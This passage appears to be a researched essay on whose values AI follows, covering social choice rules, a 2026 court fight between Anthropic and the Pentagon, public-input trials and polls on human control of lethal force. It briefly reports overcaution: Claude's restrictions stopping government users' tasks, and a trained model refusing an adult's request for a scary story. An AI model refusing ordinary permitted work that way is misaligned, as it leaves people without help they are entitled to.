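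Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, could help them decide whom to ask, what to ask for and how to combine the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already shown in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the usual method in effect applies the Borda count when people disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. A chatbot could therefore rank one answer above another because of a third answer that hardly anyone liked, just as D changed the winner in the vote between H and O.

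Later work has found the voting cycle in AI training too. A reward model ranks options by numerical score, and no set of scores can put H above O, O above D and D above H. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no such cycles.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) proposes a rule that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the majorities. In the example with three equal groups, it would give each principle a one-in-three chance. That could work well for a chatbot, which can give different answers to different people, but few citizens would accept a random decision about whether people control their country's missiles.

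Social choice theory is useful because it shows the side effects of each rule for combining judgments. It doesn't determine which side effects matter most, and it assumes the list of voters is already settled. A company that adopts an excellent rule still has to choose whose judgments to count, as does anyone who runs a trial of public input.

Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to decide for themselves what AI systems should pursue on their behalf, under many legitimate centres of oversight instead of "one institutional or moral chokepoint". They add that this does not mean satisfying every preference, however misguided. Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now make many of these decisions. Letting users choose would partly address Tasioulas's complaint that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites choose the values in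 AI systems, often with little democratic control.

A community and its members may define flourishing differently. Suppose that parents in a strict religious town want an AI tutor that steers girls toward early marriage, and one of the girls wants to study engineering. Someone has to decide whose definition the tutor follows. The case for the girl is strong, but it relies on valuing her agency, which her parents may rank below obedience. Separate definitions are also possible only where people can live with different answers, as neighbours can with tutors but not with policy on nuclear war.

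### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the U.S. government fought over which of them could set limits on military AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

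On 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". He gave the company three days to give in, after which he would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

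Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

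Both sides could claim to defend human control. Anthropic did not want Claude to kill without a person involved, and the department did not want a company to control what elected leaders could do. The department's argument deserves serious attention from anyone who values self-government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a lawyer who supported the government in court, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital technology (Thayer, 2026).

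The best evidence for that worry comes from Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. He testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer who has to wait for a company's answer during an attack has little control. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its terms of use. The company could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not change or shut down the model once the department had it. Amodei said that the department makes military decisions and private companies do not. Anthropic was claiming something closer to a right to refuse to sell its product for two purposes.

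"All lawful uses" is not a neutral standard either, because it assumes that legislators have kept up with the technology. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". But its main argument on autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable, a reason that would not justify a permanent limit.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favour. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first statute. She decided to grant a permanent injunction, but said the department could still choose another supplier.

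A month later, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld Claude's exclusion under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. He added that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had considered one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and given it little weight. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

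Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Anthropic's supporters in the case included Catholic theologians, retired military officers, former judges, investors and employees of its competitors. They probably took the same side for very different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein described.

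Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was already about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work.

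The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, but not on whether a machine may kill without a person's approval or who should settle that question. Even if Anthropic wins, limits that apply to every supplier would have to come from Congress.

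## What trials of public input into AI values have shown

Since 2023, AI companies and non-profits have asked thousands of people outside the labs what values AI systems should follow. In the first large trial, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let about a thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot.

### Rules written by a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 1,002 participants used a website called Polis to vote on short statements about how the AI should behave. They could then add their own. The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements as examples. They later removed duplicates, insults and anything that written principles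 could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, on which participants cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into 75 principles. They then trained two otherwise identical versions of a language model, one to follow the public's principles and the other to follow Anthropic's own.

The two sets shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why it was real, while the other declined to give a view. It also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because one principle favoured the response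 that was "least scary", though the people who voted for that principle probably did not mean it to keep such stories from adults.

The model based on public input was an experiment. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken a principle about disability rights from this research and added it to its own constitution, though the company still decided what to add.

### What the scoring rule kept and discarded

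To choose the statements, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups that voted alike, and found two. For each statement *s*, it then estimated the share of each group *g* that agreed, and multiplied the shares together:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement scores 1 if everybody agrees with it and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. The organisers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or higher. In the invented example below, group A has 80 members and group B has 20.

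| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should tell the truth | 95% | 90% | 94% | 0.86 | Keep |
| A person should approve every irreversible decision | 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.72 | Discard |
| The common good should come before individual rights | 85% | 20% | 72% | 0.17 | Discard |
| Individual liberty should come before the common good | 25% | 90% | 38% | 0.23 | Discard |

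A large majority supports the third statement, but the score prevents that majority from outvoting group B. The second has strong support in both groups but misses the cut-off by 0.003. The real cut-off had no moral basis either. The organisers chose it to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's, because they thought this would make the training more likely to work.

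The score also depends on the number of groups. If 90 percent of each of two groups support a statement, it scores 0.81. If the software finds four groups with the same level of support, the statement scores 0.66 and fails the same test.

The last two statements resemble two that the real trial discarded because neither won enough support across the groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore did not settle this conflict, although the model would still have to respond to requests that raised it.

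Some of the principles that passed also conflicted. Under one, the model should prefer the response least likely to let a person come to harm through inaction, and under another, the response that "most respects human autonomy". Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he wants to stop taking his heart medicine. The first principle suggests pressing him to continue, and the second suggests giving him the facts and accepting his choice. Supporters of the performance view and humanists disagree about this kind of case, and the public had endorsed principles that support both sides. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

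### Agreement drafted by an AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a method that requires participants to respond to opposing views, which voting on separate statements does not. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model to mediate between members of small British groups who disagreed about subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each person wrote an opinion. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and used a voting rule to pick a winner from those rankings. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

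In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred an AI system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

Compared with the Polis vote, this is better evidence that people can move closer together when their values conflict. But the topics did not include AI, and the trial did not change any model's values. The researchers had also trained the mediator to maximise the group's approval, and one way to win approval is to leave out the hardest point. A group split over whether a program should sentence criminals might unanimously endorse "AI should support the courts responsibly", which is too vague to guide a judge or an engineer.

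People seem willing to let AI help them find common ground but not to be bound by the result. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of those it asked, 38 percent said AI should help find common ground "whenever it might be useful", but only 13.5 percent would base new rules on the common ground AI identified.

### OpenAI's public reviewers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a trial with about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. That figure probably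 counts pairs of replies, in which case a random ranking would have scored about 50 percent. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, partly with the help of another AI model. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant. It said that public input was less likely to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, where a limit on what AI may control would presumably belong.

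Participants judged each kind of behaviour separately, so in OpenAI's example, people could rank erotic replies without having to consider children's safety. OpenAI's later article *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". In this trial, however, the public only advised OpenAI, which kept decisive control.

### International dialogues

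The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular international consultations called Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* (2025) counts six dialogues that year with over 10,000 participants, while its *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven with more than 6,000. The organisation turns the results into tests for AI models. It says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used its findings, but they did so voluntarily.

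In a separate American trial, the organisation asked about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in an AI system. It reports more than 70 percent consensus across the groups, and the trial produced 107 criteria for judging a model's answers. People who disagree about politics can therefore agree on a fairly detailed standard. This may be easier for bias than for most subjects, because political opponents can both want a system that favours neither side.

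*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) is more sceptical. It analyses PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models and their opinions of the answers, and concludes that companies rely on an "illusion of consensus". Nearly everyone wants truthful AI, but people differ on how to tell what is true. For example, two users might both vote for truthfulness but disagree about whether a chatbot should trust a health ministry. People disagree openly on other subjects, such as how human a chatbot should seem and what it should refuse to do.

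### Surveys on lethal force

None of these trials asked participants to decide whether AI should control weapons, but several opinion surveys have asked about it. The broadest is reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that, without human control, machines "should never be allowed to make decisions about life and death". They also rated how appropriate it would be for the military to use an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

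| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide | Appropriateness of the automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

Support for the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions is high in all eight countries. An automatic system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country surveyed, including China, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Many people must therefore have agreed with the principle and also found the system acceptable.

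Some respondents may have imagined the system shooting down drones, or assumed that an officer had set its limits beforehand. In several countries, about a quarter of respondents did not rate the system, so the two averages also come from partly different people. But the gap is large enough that agreement with the general principle is a poor guide to which weapons people would forbid.

American polls show similar support for the principle. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll for a technology think tank, surveyed 1,976 adults in February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It found that 79 percent thought a human should always make the final decision before the use of lethal force. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for a group that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. It found that 75 percent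 agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment", and 73 percent supported requiring a human operator's approval. But 29 percent agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be able to decide "on their own when to take a human life", so at least 4 percent of respondents must have agreed with both this statement and the one about human judgment.

Opinion also depends on what other countries do. In 2025 Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it, but support rose to 53 percent if other countries developed them first. People who change their minds for this reason are treating human control as a goal they will trade for security.

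No published survey seems to have asked the public directly whether AI should be able to launch nuclear weapons. The closest is a June 2025 poll by UMass Amherst and YouGov, taken while Israel and then the United States were attacking Iranian nuclear sites. In it, 32 percent of respondents wanted the president to keep sole authority to launch, 47 percent would allow nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21 percent would never allow it. If most Americans do not trust one person with this decision, a rule that only requires a human to make it would not satisfy them.

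### When respondents assume that AI is more accurate

People who oppose AI judges because they make mistakes might accept more accurate ones. To test this, the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents in its 2026 survey to assume that AI decides more accurately than people. Even then, 70.6 percent said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45 percent agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

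The same survey provides the best evidence that many people value human control for more than its results. In it, 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7 percent wanted AI to make their community's decisions for them. Only 8.4 percent wanted another person to make them, and about half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI that explained the issues. These respondents wanted a say of their own, which is closer to the humanist argument from self-government than to a preference for human officials.

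The sample is a serious limitation, because 67 percent of participants were under 35 and all took part online. Their views on who decides better are also unstable. In the organisation's 2025 dialogues, 58 percent thought AI could decide better than their *local* representatives.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults a similar question about medicine on 19–23 March. If an AI tool were proven to be "more accurate than a human in reading medical scans", 81 percent said they would rely on a combination of AI and a human, 14 percent on a human alone and 3 percent on AI alone. Respondents may have assumed that the combination would be the most accurate choice. The pollsters did not mention that, when the AI is better than the person, the combination is often not the most accurate choice, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. The answers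 therefore do not show that patients would accept worse diagnoses to keep a doctor involved.

Some respondents may also not have accepted the assumption that the AI judge would be more accurate. In the same poll, 76 percent said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Someone who thinks chatbots make things up may still picture an unreliable machine when rejecting a "more accurate" AI judge.

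Support for AI is very low when people are asked about it acting alone, with no mention of accuracy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make the final decision without supervision on parole, priority for medical treatment, hiring or loans.

### What a trial would need before it could bind anyone

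These surveys would give a legislature good reason to consider human control, but they could not settle where the limits should be. To settle that, the organizers of a trial would first have to ask participants whether AI should make a particular decision at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as the first point in an AI system's development at which the public should have a say. Anthropic and OpenAI both started later, by asking how a chatbot should behave once it existed.

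Participants would also have to consider the harm that human control could cause. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 10 of every 1,000 defendants. Researchers could ask people whether they would still want a human judge if a program wrongly imprisoned 9, 5 or only 1. Somebody who switches to the program at 5 is applying a penalty to it, while somebody who never switches is treating human judgment as a constraint. Existing surveys describe the AI only as "more accurate", so their results don't distinguish between these two positions. For nuclear weapons, researchers could vary the yearly chance of an accidental war in the same way, while explaining that nobody can measure the real figure.

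The answers would then have to hold up when the wording changed, after participants had heard the best arguments against their view, and again some months later. Participants should consider the rule alongside particular cases, such as a ship's missile defence, because the nine-country survey suggests that people accept exceptions they had not thought of. To limit the organiser's influence, supporters and opponents of human control could each write half of the briefing material. The Morning Consult polls for ITIF and ARI are mildly reassuring about that influence, since sponsors with different outlooks got similar answers.

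A randomly selected group would represent the public better than an online panel does. For questions about nuclear weapons, the group would also have to include people outside the country that owns them, which no government has much reason to arrange.

Finally, someone with authority would have to promise beforehand to act on the result. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly could not change the law itself, but parliament studied its proposal, and voters approved a change in a referendum the following year. A trial on AI could work the same way if a legislature agreed to vote on the participants' exact text and to explain any refusal in public.

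A trial should have to meet a higher standard to justify giving AI control than to justify a ban, because a later assembly can repeal a ban but may be unable to take back control of nuclear weapons in time.
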